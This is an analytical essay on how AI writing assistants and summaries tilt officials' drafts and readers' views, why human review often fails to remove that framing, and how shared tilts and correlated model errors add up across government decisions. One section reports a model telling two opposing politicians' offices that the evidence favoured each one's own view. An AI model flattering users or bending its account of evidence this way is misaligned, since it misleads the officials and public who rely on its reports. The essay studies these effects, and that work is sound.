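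Few participants noticed anything. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the first experiment, about 30 per cent of people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. An official who deletes a suggestion may therefore still be influenced by it. However, participants chose whether to accept anything, so those who refused are not a random group. The researchers also measured opinions only in the short term, and an effect that fades within a week would matter much less to a ministry.

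*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of how an AI system's framing survives human review. The researchers asked 19 people to write about social media with a slanted AI assistant, then interviewed each of them using a replay of their session. Suggestions appeared whenever a writer stopped typing for about two seconds, which is when people work out what to say next. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

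After reading a suggestion, most writers asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which is a much easier test than asking what they thought. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Writers then adapted the text to sound like themselves. One was unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms, so they deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" but kept the rest of the sentence.

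The writers interviewed felt in control throughout because they could change anything they liked. An official summarising the replies about bottles would be in the same position. If she pauses after "Many small shops" and the assistant offers "raised concerns about cost", she will probably keep the phrase, since many did. She won't have had to choose between that and an equally accurate phrase about hygiene.

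Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. When a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high. If one writer in five would otherwise have mentioned addiction, that increase would raise the share to about one in two. Even in the words that people typed themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Some of this association must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because an assistant that continues a writer's text will suggest more about whatever she has already started on. But the researchers who collected the logs had randomly assigned people to a favourable or a critical assistant, and the two groups wrote about noticeably different topics.

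The logs come from Jakesch's experiment, and he, Bhat and Naaman worked on both 2026 papers. The results therefore support one another less than results from three separate teams would. The logs also cast some doubt on the time savings that officials report. Writers took an average of 31 per cent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions.

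### Drafts from ordinary models

In all of these experiments, somebody had told the model which side to take. Officials mostly use models without such an instruction, and often ask for a whole draft. The question then is whether the draft tilts at all towards one conclusion, and whether the person who approves it removes the tilt.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how much of an AI system's framing survives human review. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave an opinion on three political proposals, first as a number from 0 to 100, then as bullet points, and then as a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three ordinary models (from Anthropic, DeepSeek or OpenAI, all now superseded) received one of these versions and wrote its own paragraph. The researchers asked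 each participant to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose between it and their own paragraph.

Writers changed the model's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and most of the changes were minor. In 63 per cent of cases, writers preferred it to their own. The researchers then gave both versions to 10,017 readers, who did not know that AI was involved. For the main comparison, the researchers kept the writers' edits and left out the 16 per cent of cases in which the writer preferred her own paragraph. Any remaining differences had therefore passed review by the writer, who knew her own opinion best.

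On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme, and readers found the text 23.4 points more informative. The writers also seemed more optimistic and less angry. All three models shifted readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed least confident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed sure of themselves gained fewer than three.

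This could matter for the bottle scheme. A junior official might write in her notes that small shops seem worried about storage, though she has read only some of the replies. The model might rewrite this as "storage is a significant concern for small shops." Her manager would then read a better-written claim that is firmer than her evidence supports, possibly with some of the shopkeepers' irritation removed.

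The writers may have been right to approve the text. More than half of those who preferred the model's version said that it reflected their opinion better than their own attempt. People often struggle to put their views into words, and a firmer paragraph may be what they had meant. But most writers also told the researchers that they did not want AI to make their politics seem more extreme, and then approved text that did so. The official's approval is harder to defend, because she is describing what 9,000 other people wrote, and her feeling that the summary sounds right is poor evidence about them.

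The participants were also online volunteers rather than office staff, and they faced no consequences for approving a poor paragraph, so they may have reviewed less carefully. Röttger and colleagues accept that people with more at stake might edit more. But they studied political opinions, where confidence and extremity are easier to notice than in a note on shop sizes.

### Reading the summary alone

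Most people who depend on an AI draft never edit it. The minister, her adviser and perhaps the finance ministry only read the two-page draft.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested how a summary affects readers who can also see the underlying material. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page carried the same 12 short results for its topic, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. A comparison group of 396 people saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, with instructions to mention only benefits or only harms.

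The summary contained only information already on the page, and readers in all groups spent about the same time there. On a six-point scale, the benefits summary still moved attitudes 0.38 points towards its side, and the harms summary moved them 0.40 points the other way. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so if attitudes follow a normal curve, about 60 per cent of people who saw a summary would be further towards its side than the average person who saw none.

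The effects on policy support were more mixed. The harms summary changed people's support for a related policy, such as restrictions on selling raw milk, by about a third of a point, while the benefits summary had no clear effect. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes somewhat more than those in the middle, but placement made no clear difference to policy support. Benefits summaries had more influence on people who said they knew little about the subject, so a minister in her first month may be easier to sway than the official who has worked on packaging for ten years.

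Readers could not click on any of the results, and they answered immediately. The experiment also had no group that read a one-sided summary written by a person, so a slanted note from a human official might have moved people just as much, as the ordinary-administration view would suggest. Still, the result shows that putting the evidence on the same page is not enough to cancel the framing above it.

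Röttger and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human text using two new groups of readers. In the first, 802 people each received 20 pence and decided how much to send to the writer of a paragraph, who would receive triple the amount and could return some of it. They sent an average of 1.56 pence more to writers whose text came from a model. In the second, 7,996 people rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted text moved them 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writer's own version, and 2.87 points further where the model had most changed the impression readers got of the writer. Where the model had changed that impression little, its text was no more persuasive. These effects are small, and a superior reading an official's text would have no way of knowing how much of the official's apparent certainty was her own.

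### Caseworkers and civil servants

People who do a job for a living might review more carefully than volunteers. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide the claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme, drawn from a benchmark of 770 difficult questions with expert-checked answers. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question from what looked like a chatbot. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance and set their overall accuracy at levels ranging from 53 to 100 per cent.

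Caseworkers answered 49 per cent of questions correctly on their own, and chatbot suggestions raised that by an average of 21 percentage points. Even the least accurate group of chatbots, which were right 53 to 73 per cent of the time, raised scores by eight points. A fair account of delegation has to include these gains, because a caseworker who tells a family the wrong rule can cost them money they need for food.

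The average doesn't show what happened when a suggestion was wrong. Gosciak and colleagues looked separately at 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with an incorrect suggestion. Without help, caseworkers got 38 per cent of these right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73 per cent, and an incorrect one lowered it by 18 points, to about 20 per cent, roughly what random guessing would achieve.

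Incorrect suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which at least three quarters of caseworkers answered correctly without help. An incorrect suggestion cut accuracy on these questions by about two thirds. A correct suggestion can add at most 25 percentage points, while an incorrect one takes away 50 or more, so a chatbot has to be right at least two thirds of the time to improve accuracy on easy questions. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact figure is uncertain.

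The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or practically zero. They said they followed about 70 per cent of its suggestions, and the rate did not vary noticeably with its quality. They therefore rejected good advice too, and even with a perfect chatbot they missed about a third of the hard questions. They applied the same general level of trust to all suggestions rather than simply obeying the chatbot.

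The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the trial measured how well they spotted errors from memory. At work, some would have checked the manual. About 37 per cent also failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely, although the researchers thought caseworkers might be similarly inattentive on a normal working day.

The main evidence on the other side comes from the Netherlands. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked people to imagine they were school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 for expected performance. Half learned that an algorithm had produced the score, and half that human consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate. The teacher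 with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which to believe.

Few participants followed the score. In the first two experiments, with 1,509 members of the public, 11.1 per cent let the lowest-scoring teacher go when the score came from an algorithm and 10.5 per cent when it came from consultants, a difference that could easily be chance. The third experiment, in February 2021, involved 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who were less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants (roughly 5 per cent against 8, an odds ratio of 0.54). None of this looks like automation bias, and the civil servants seem to have shown the opposite tendency.

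People seem quite willing to overrule a machine when evidence in front of them contradicts it, which helps reconcile the two sets of results. The Dutch participants needed only a few seconds to see the conflict because the contrary evidence was in the next column, in plain language, while the caseworkers had only the suggestion and their own memory. A summary of 9,000 replies rarely comes with contrary evidence.

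The Dutch experiments also predate drafting assistants. Participants rejected a bare number in favour of a personnel officer's written evaluation, but language models can produce written evaluations too. If a chatbot had written the officer's paragraph, the same preference for prose might have led participants to follow the machine. The experiment would be well worth repeating with that change.

The timing of the third experiment also matters, because the Dutch government had resigned the month before over the childcare benefits scandal. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of government use of algorithms. Among those who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the difference between the algorithm and the consultants was small enough to be due to chance.

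### Three causes of the Dutch benefits scandal

Both an algorithm and human officials contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, although people often attribute it to the algorithm alone. The tax authority's algorithm used nationality to help decide which families to flag. Officials then checked the selected files by hand and sometimes asked families for more information. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

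The third was the law, which the tax authority and the courts for years read so strictly that a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit over a small error or a missing contribution. Some families received demands for tens of thousands of euros. Many of those wrongly accused of fraud had dual nationality. A fairer algorithm would have changed who came under suspicion, but would not have reduced the demands.

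The second cause is the important one for the question of review, because a human check did not remove the bias. Officials were not necessarily deferring to a computer. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment, with members of the public, 12.3 per cent of participants followed a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6 per cent when she had a Dutch one. Whether the score came from an algorithm or from people made no clear difference. The result is only just significant, and it did not appear among the civil servants, perhaps because the scandal had made them careful. But it suggests that reviewers may be least likely to question an output that fits what they already believe.

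### What nobody has tested

The strongest results on framing come from experiments in which researchers deliberately slanted the tools and the participants were volunteers with no stake in the outcome. Röttger and colleagues used ordinary models, but volunteers again approved the drafts. The caseworkers and the Dutch civil servants were professionals, but they dealt with planted errors and an invented score. None of these experiments tested working officials who used an ordinary model on a real file and had to sign the draft.

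This makes it risky to apply any of the numbers to a ministry. A deliberate slant is probably stronger than an ordinary model's tilt, and an official who knows the subject and may have to defend the text in parliament has more reason to read it closely. But she may also have six more drafts waiting, and she may use the same tool every day for years, while most of the volunteers used it once. A ministry could test this fairly easily by giving the same 500 replies to 60 officials, having half of them start from a model's summary, and comparing what they were willing to sign.

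### When a check is not worth the time

Even an official who could spot every mistake in an AI system's output might decide not to check it against the underlying record, because checking can take more time and effort than she expects it to be worth.

Suppose that a proper check takes 30 minutes, that one draft in 50 is wrong, and that a wrong draft costs her 10 hours of corrections and apologies. Checking saves her those 10 hours once in 50 drafts, which averages 12 minutes per draft. She would be spending 30 minutes to save 12, so she skips the check. More generally, checking pays for her only if

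p × d × L > c,

where p is the share of drafts that are wrong, d is the chance that a check catches the error, L is what an uncaught error costs her and c is the time the check takes. The table changes one assumption at a time and otherwise keeps the figures from the example.

| Assumption | Expected saving per draft | Cost of the check | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 12 minutes | 30 minutes | No |
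| One draft in 15 is wrong | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | Yes |
| An error costs the official 30 hours | 36 minutes | 30 minutes | Yes |
| Good references cut the check to 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 10 minutes | Just about |
| The check catches only half the errors | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | No |
| An error also costs other people 100 hours | 132 minutes, of which 12 are hers | 30 minutes | Yes for the public, no for her |

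The last row describes a good deal of government work. If a wrong refusal sends a claimant through months of appeals, the claimant bears most of the harm, and the official who skipped the check may never hear about it. Her employer can narrow the gap by giving her time to check and making her answer for errors that reach the public.

A better model can temporarily increase the number of errors that reach the public. Suppose one draft in 15 is wrong and a check catches 90 per cent of errors. Checking then saves 36 minutes on average, so the official does it, and about 0.7 per cent of her drafts go out with an error. If the supplier improves the model so that only one draft in 50 is wrong, checking is no longer worth her time. She stops, and 2 per cent of her drafts go out with an error, three times as many as before.

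Real officials do not make this calculation explicitly, and many check their work because they take pride in it or because the rules require it. The example also concerns errors, which somebody may eventually notice and complain about. The official has less reason to look for a slanted summary than for a false one. If the summary puts cost first and every sentence is true, no one will send it back, so missing the slant has almost no consequences for her. Finding it would also mean reading a few hundred replies, which takes far longer than 30 minutes.

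### Remedies

Warnings are the easiest remedy, but they have worked poorly, including in the second autocomplete experiment, where they failed. Röttger and colleagues also tested them with 669 new writers, some of whom had to acknowledge a notice saying, for example, that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notices did not reliably change how often people edited the AI's draft or preferred it to their own. A banner telling officials to check important information is unlikely to work better.

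Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Everyone in the study by Röttger and colleagues had written a full paragraph before seeing the model's version, and most still preferred the model's. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about 33 per cent of the time and otherwise kept their own. Forming an opinion first therefore offers some resistance, but much less than one might hope.

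The material an official gives the model may matter more than what she thought beforehand. Röttger and colleagues found that the model changed readers' impressions by 10.5 points on average when it was given only a number, and by about 5 or 6 points when it rewrote or improved the writer's own paragraph. An official who drafts the summary herself and asks only for better prose would therefore let in roughly half as much of the model's framing as one who asks for a summary from scratch, but she would lose most of the time the tool was supposed to save.

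Linking each claim in the summary to the replies behind it might cut a 30-minute check to 10. Gosciak and colleagues recommend exploring word-for-word citations from the rules and are now studying whether these citations make caseworkers more accurate. They also cite earlier work in which citations increased people's trust, which would be unhelpful if people trusted the links without opening them. Links also don't show what the summary leaves out. The official can check every claim about cost and never learn that 700 people wrote about hygiene. The Dutch experiments suggest that putting contrary evidence beside the conclusion may work better, for instance a short list of the most common points missing from the summary.

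Developers could also reduce the tilt before anyone reviews the draft. Röttger and colleagues first gave the model a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position, but it made no significant difference. They then had the model write several versions and trained a second program to choose the one that least changed how the writer came across. This cut the added extremity by 55 per cent. But writers preferred the model's text in only 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent, because it also sounded less clear and less confident. Suppliers that want satisfied customers therefore have little reason to offer this method.

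The arithmetic for sampling is the strongest, but it has the least evidence because none of these experiments tested it. If a ministry produces 3,000 drafts a year with AI, checking every one would take 1,500 hours. Checking 150 thoroughly, chosen at random, would take 75. If one draft in 50 is wrong, that sample has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). The other 2,850 drafts would still go out unchecked, so sampling does little for a person whose letter is wrong. But the ministry would learn roughly how often its drafts are wrong, which the caseworkers in Los Angeles could not judge for themselves.

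Sampling can also reveal a slant that no single check would catch. For each of 30 consultations, the ministry could ask an official who has not seen the model's summary to write her own from the same replies. If the two summaries of one consultation put different issues first, that may be a matter of taste. But if the model's summaries put cost first in 25 of the 30 consultations and the officials' summaries do in 12, the ministry has found a pattern to investigate. It would still have to decide whether the model or its staff had described the replies more fairly.

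## Whether many small influences add up or cancel out

If a model puts cost slightly ahead of hygiene in one consultation summary, it probably does little harm. But a government produces thousands of such documents, and the effect on policy depends on whether the others lean the same way. A tilt is a push of any size towards one conclusion in a draft, summary or recommendation. Tilts in different directions mostly cancel out over many documents, but a shared tilt, which recurs across many tasks because the same model performs them, adds up.

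### Why a small shared tilt can outweigh large individual ones

Picture 10,000 decisions about rules for shops, with a different official drafting each one. Give every draft a number for its tilt, positive if it leans towards the shops and negative if it leans against them. In this illustration the numbers average zero and have a spread (standard deviation) of σ. They are also independent, so knowing one official's tilt would not help anyone guess the next official's. The variances of independent numbers add up, so N drafts have a total variance of Nσ², and the typical size of the net shift is

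σ√N.

With N = 10,000 and σ = 1, that is 100. Almost all of the pushes have cancelled out.

Now let one model write all the drafts, with the same tilt b each time. The net shift is

Nb,

which for b = 0.1 comes to 1,000. Each push is a tenth of the size of a typical official's, but together they move the total ten times as far.

The shared tilt exceeds the staff's own variation only when N is greater than (σ/b)², which here is 100. In an office that made 50 such decisions a year, the staff's own variation would typically cause a shift of about 7 and the model a shift of 5, so the office might never notice the model's part.

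Tilts can also be partly shared. If ρ is the correlation between the tilts of any two drafts (0 when they are unrelated, 1 when they always move together), the variance of the total is

σ²[N + N(N − 1)ρ].

The second term grows with the number of pairs of drafts, and 10,000 drafts form about 50 million pairs. A correlation of only 0.01 therefore raises the typical net shift from 100 to about 1,005. This is close to the 1,000 from the model because a common influence with a typical size of 0.1 would produce a correlation of 0.01.

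The formula applies to people too, which supports the ordinary-administration view. Officials attend the same training, follow the same manual and try to please the same minister, so their tilts are surely not independent. If the correlation among them is 0.01, their typical net shift is already about 1,005 even without an AI model. Adding a model then makes a large difference only if its tilt is stronger than the one officials already share, points in a different direction, or reaches offices that used to have little in common.

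### One model and one official

The number of people who get a different answer depends on more than the net shift. An agency might score a million applications and approve every score above 0. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), a model that adds 0.1 to each score would change the outcome for applications that scored between −0.1 and 0. These are about 4 per cent of the total, or roughly 40,000.

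An official who is ten times as biased as the model, adding a full point to every score, changes about 34 per cent of her outcomes. She handles only 500 cases, so this affects 171 people. After about 4,300 cases, the model has changed more outcomes in total than she has. The table varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Illustration | Outcomes changed |
|---|---|
| Model with a tilt of 0.1, one million cases | 39,800 |
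| Human review removes half the tilt | 19,900 |
| Officials use the model in one case in ten | 4,000 |
| Officials keep their own tilts, half of them +1 and half −1 | 24,200 |
| The agency approves only scores above 2 | 6,000 |
| One official with a tilt of 1, 500 cases | 171 |

The model changes fewer outcomes when the agency approves only scores above 2, because few applications are close to that cutoff. Approvals still rise by about a quarter, from 22,750 to 28,700. A clear case gets the same answer with or without the tilt, so a shared tilt changes the most outcomes where the rules leave many cases close to the cutoff.

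Suppose 2,000 biased officials handle 500 cases each, 1,000 of them with a tilt of +1 and 1,000 with −1. They change about 341,000 outcomes, far more than the model, but they wrongly refuse about as many people as they wrongly approve. If the direction of each official's tilt is random, the typical net change in approvals is about 7,600. A claimant might reasonably prefer the model because it gives fewer people the wrong answer, but it moves the agency's overall policy about five times as far as the officials do.

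These numbers are illustrations, and they rest on generous assumptions: the tilt is the same in every case, review removes the same share of it everywhere, and the agency's decisions would otherwise be correct. How much framing survives review is uncertain. Small tilts also add up only if they share a direction. A habit of stressing cost might favour an exemption in the bottle scheme and delay in a plan for flood defences. Together, these might amount to a tilt towards less government spending, but not to one for or against shops. A model could have thousands of small tilts that never combine into a direction anyone would recognise as a policy.

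### Evidence that models lean in consistent ways

The best evidence about policy documents comes from *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), which compiled 91 laws and other policies on AI and sorted the possible aims of such policies into five groups: antitrust, industrial policy, national security, civil and human rights, and safety and security. Six commercial models scored policies from 0 to 100 on detailed checklists for each aim. All six received the same instructions, written to resemble what a policy analyst might type.

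The models mostly agreed on the main aim but disagreed about the others. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Thinking both gave antitrust 100 for the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, but gave industrial policy 2.5 and 0 respectively. For the AI section of an American defence bill, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 39 to national security and 0 to civil rights, while GPT-5.2 also gave 46 to safety and security. An official who asked what else the defence bill did would have got a fuller answer from GPT-5.2.

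*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), the same researchers' article about the study, reports that Grok collapsed a document into one dominant category in nearly two thirds of cases. In over a third, it put more than 80 per cent of its weight on a single aim. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise several aims. If an agency used Grok for everything, this habit would be a shared tilt. It doesn't obviously favour the left or the right, but officials would keep reading that a bill was about its headline subject and little else. In the bottle consultation, the summary might cover cost and leave out hygiene.

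The evidence is more limited than the article suggests. The article says the pattern held in another 883 documents, but the working paper compares only two commercial models on these, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The two models produced broadly similar totals for three of the five aims and differed mainly over whether cybersecurity documents belonged under national security or safety. The article also groups Kimi with Grok, while the working paper groups it with GPT-5.2 and Claude. The working paper gives detailed scores for only five of the 91 policies.

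Carvão and colleagues also compare the commercial models with their own tool, which finds several aims in nearly every document. It measures how close each 200-word passage is to the description of each aim and keeps the highest score, so one relevant passage in a long law is enough for an aim to count. They acknowledge that this kind of software tends to push scores towards the middle. The tool may therefore be finding too many aims, rather than the commercial models finding too few. This does not affect the differences between the commercial models, although the study cannot show how much of those differences comes from training, hidden instructions or ordinary variation between runs. The study also had no comparison group of human analysts, who may also favour a document's headline aims.

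Forecasting provides a more direct measure of a tilt, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of a "yes" on 568 since-settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three models leaned towards "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Their typical error on a single question was around 40 points, so nobody could have detected the lean from one answer. If ministries used these models to judge whether retailers would sue or a supplier would fail, they would all overestimate such risks, whichever of the three companies they bought from.

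Other tests find political leanings that several companies' models share. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, from the body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, found that models from five developers were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale. It describes chatbots as historically leaning liberal, with Grok as an exception. A quiz about party politics is weak evidence of how the same model would summarise letters from shopkeepers. Reluctance to criticise certain governments is more relevant to government work, since a foreign ministry might well ask for a briefing on one of them.

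### Models that agree with whoever is asking

If a model adjusts its answers to what each user wants to hear, its bias has no fixed direction, so the simple sum Nb does not describe it. Tests by AlgorithmWatch suggest that this happens at least sometimes. In the one test where the model reversed its account of the evidence, a policy analyst asked it for replies to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of the Social Democrat Saskia Esken and one from the office of the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model wrote to Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to Merz's office that it favoured caution, with "medium" confidence both times.

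The emails differed in more than the politician's name. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation, while Merz's office wrote that it worried about the burden of complying with it. The model may have been responding to these opinions, which real officials would often include, rather than to the party.

Flattery of this kind weakens a uniform tilt. Suppose two parties with opposite views govern in coalition, and each runs half the ministries. Flattery might move 5,000 decisions by 0.1 in one direction and 5,000 by 0.1 in the other. The net shift across the government would be zero, but each party's ministries would have shifted by a total of 500 towards that party's existing views.

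But a single governing party appoints every minister, so officials in every department write for ministers with similar views. All 10,000 tilts then point the same way, and the net shift is again 1,000, towards the government's opinion. The direction would change if a different party won an election. Opponents of the government may dislike this as much as any other shared tilt, but it leaves the decision with the people voters chose.

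Shared prompting habits can have the same effect. Some of the guidance that AlgorithmWatch reviewed recommends adding context to a prompt, such as which minister will read the answer, and some offers ready-made templates. If forty offices use the same template, their answers may look like independent agreement when they are similar mostly because of the template.

The philosopher Michele Loi, who co-wrote the AlgorithmWatch study, has since tested another kind of context, the name attached to an argument. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one evaluation system, which rated the same texts under different organisations' names. GPT-6 Sol rated an argument about national security at 0.36 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and at 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights,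 the ratings were 0.74 for CODEPINK and 0.72 for College Republicans. The model therefore did not favour College Republicans by a constant amount across the two arguments.

The most likely explanation is that the model marked down an argument that seemed out of character for its source, though Loi has not separated this from other explanations. The effect would rarely matter if organisations mostly argued what everyone expected of them. It would affect those that didn't, such as a shopkeepers' association that supports the bottle scheme. If models in every ministry treated such replies as less credible, opinion would look more divided along familiar lines than it is. That would be a kind of shared bias, even if no side regularly benefited from it. However, two of the six systems showed little sign of the effect, and a strength rating is only a small part of what goes into a summary.

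### What everyone loses by using the same tool

Economists and computer scientists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crop if every field grows the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can make decisions worse on average, even if nothing goes wrong and the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

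In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates somewhat better. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the algorithm, the later firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use their own staff, the later firm has a separate ranking, and its first choice may be someone the other firm's staff wrongly ranked fourth.

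Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two fairly natural conditions on ranking errors, some shared algorithms are accurate enough that each of two firms does better by using one, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it, because the gain in accuracy is too small to make up for losing a second, independent ranking. This proof supports the accumulation view, since each firm makes a sensible choice and both end up worse off. A much more accurate algorithm would remove the problem, because the firm that picks second from an almost perfect list would still get a very good candidate.

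The proof depends on competition for the same candidates. Two grant offices choosing projects from one pool of applicants compete in a similar way, as do two departments recruiting engineers. Benefits offices do not compete this way, because one office loses nothing when another approves a claim. Even where the model fits, the damage may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

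For an individual, the more obvious danger is being rejected everywhere for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If all of them used one model's ranking, three quarters of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When 20 employers each picked a model at random from a set of 20, that share fell to about 20 per cent. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, it would have been below 1 per cent. Some exclusion is right, since even a perfect ranking would turn the same weak candidates away every time.

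### How much a second model adds

An official who doubts a summary can check it by pasting the same replies into another company's model. But several recent studies find that the mistakes of different companies' models are quite closely related, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if their mistakes were unrelated.

Kim and colleagues examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. On another set, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies, so a government that buys the best models from several suppliers may still get many of the same errors. The comparison with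 random guessing slightly exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and because accurate models will agree on an answer that is marked wrong when the official answer is mistaken.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such correlations into a number of independent opinions. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority opinion of 100 people and calculated

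k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. This is the variance formula for many tilts in another form. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the answer is 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72 per cent of the time, about as often as the best single model. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9 per cent of cases. Answers from human panels were more independent. Ten people's answers were worth between four and six independent opinions, depending on the dataset, although this estimate treats the people as interchangeable.

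Asking the same model again adds even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that a market in which ten copies traded forecasts was no more accurate than one copy working alone. Ten officials in ten ministries who ask the same chatbot about the same risk may believe they reached the same view separately, when together they have something closer to one and a half independent opinions.

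Spiro found the highest figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' forecasting errors, and compared it with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. Some of that correlation probably comes from the questions, whose outcomes nobody can know in advance. Two forecasters who answered "30 per cent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would miss by the same amount each time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the models share a way of thinking, though their common lean towards "yes" is harder to explain this way.

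These correlations describe errors on the same question, while a shared tilt is an average over many different questions. Two models could make similar mistakes on hard cases without leaning the same way overall, so the formula gives only a rough idea of what a government would gain by dividing its work among suppliers. The next table shows typical net shifts when the models share 10,000 decisions equally and each model's tilt has a typical size of 0.1 in either direction.

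| Number of models | Unrelated tilts | Correlation of 0.39 | Correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 577 | 770 | 920 |
| 9 | 333 | 677 | 892 |

At the correlation that Kohli measured, using three suppliers removes a bit less than a quarter of the typical shift, and adding another six removes less than a tenth more. At the higher correlation, even nine suppliers make little difference. Dividing cases among suppliers would also mean that similar claimants got different treatment depending on which model handled them. Using several suppliers is easier to justify as protection against one model with an unusually large tilt, such as Grok's tendency to identify one aim per document, than as a way to average out a tilt that all the models share.

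Several models may be more useful for finding doubtful cases than for voting on them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84 per cent of legal questions correctly, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98 per cent of the questions. A vote discards a correct answer that only a minority of models gave, but a person who sees the disagreement can look up the law. Kohli's models were right 91 per cent of the time when they all agreed and 63 per cent when at least one differed. But they disagreed on about two thirds of the items, most of which Kohli had chosen partly because people disagreed about them too. A ministry that checked every disagreement on similar material would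 save little time.

### Whether people already share the tilt

Models learn from human writing, so they may bring an office the same biases its staff already had. Spiro compared the subjects on which the models erred most with those on which Metaculus users did. The two patterns were very similar before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with a correlation of 0.87, but not afterwards. This suggests that the models had inherited human mistakes, though the comparison covers just five subject areas and only 60 questions from the later period.

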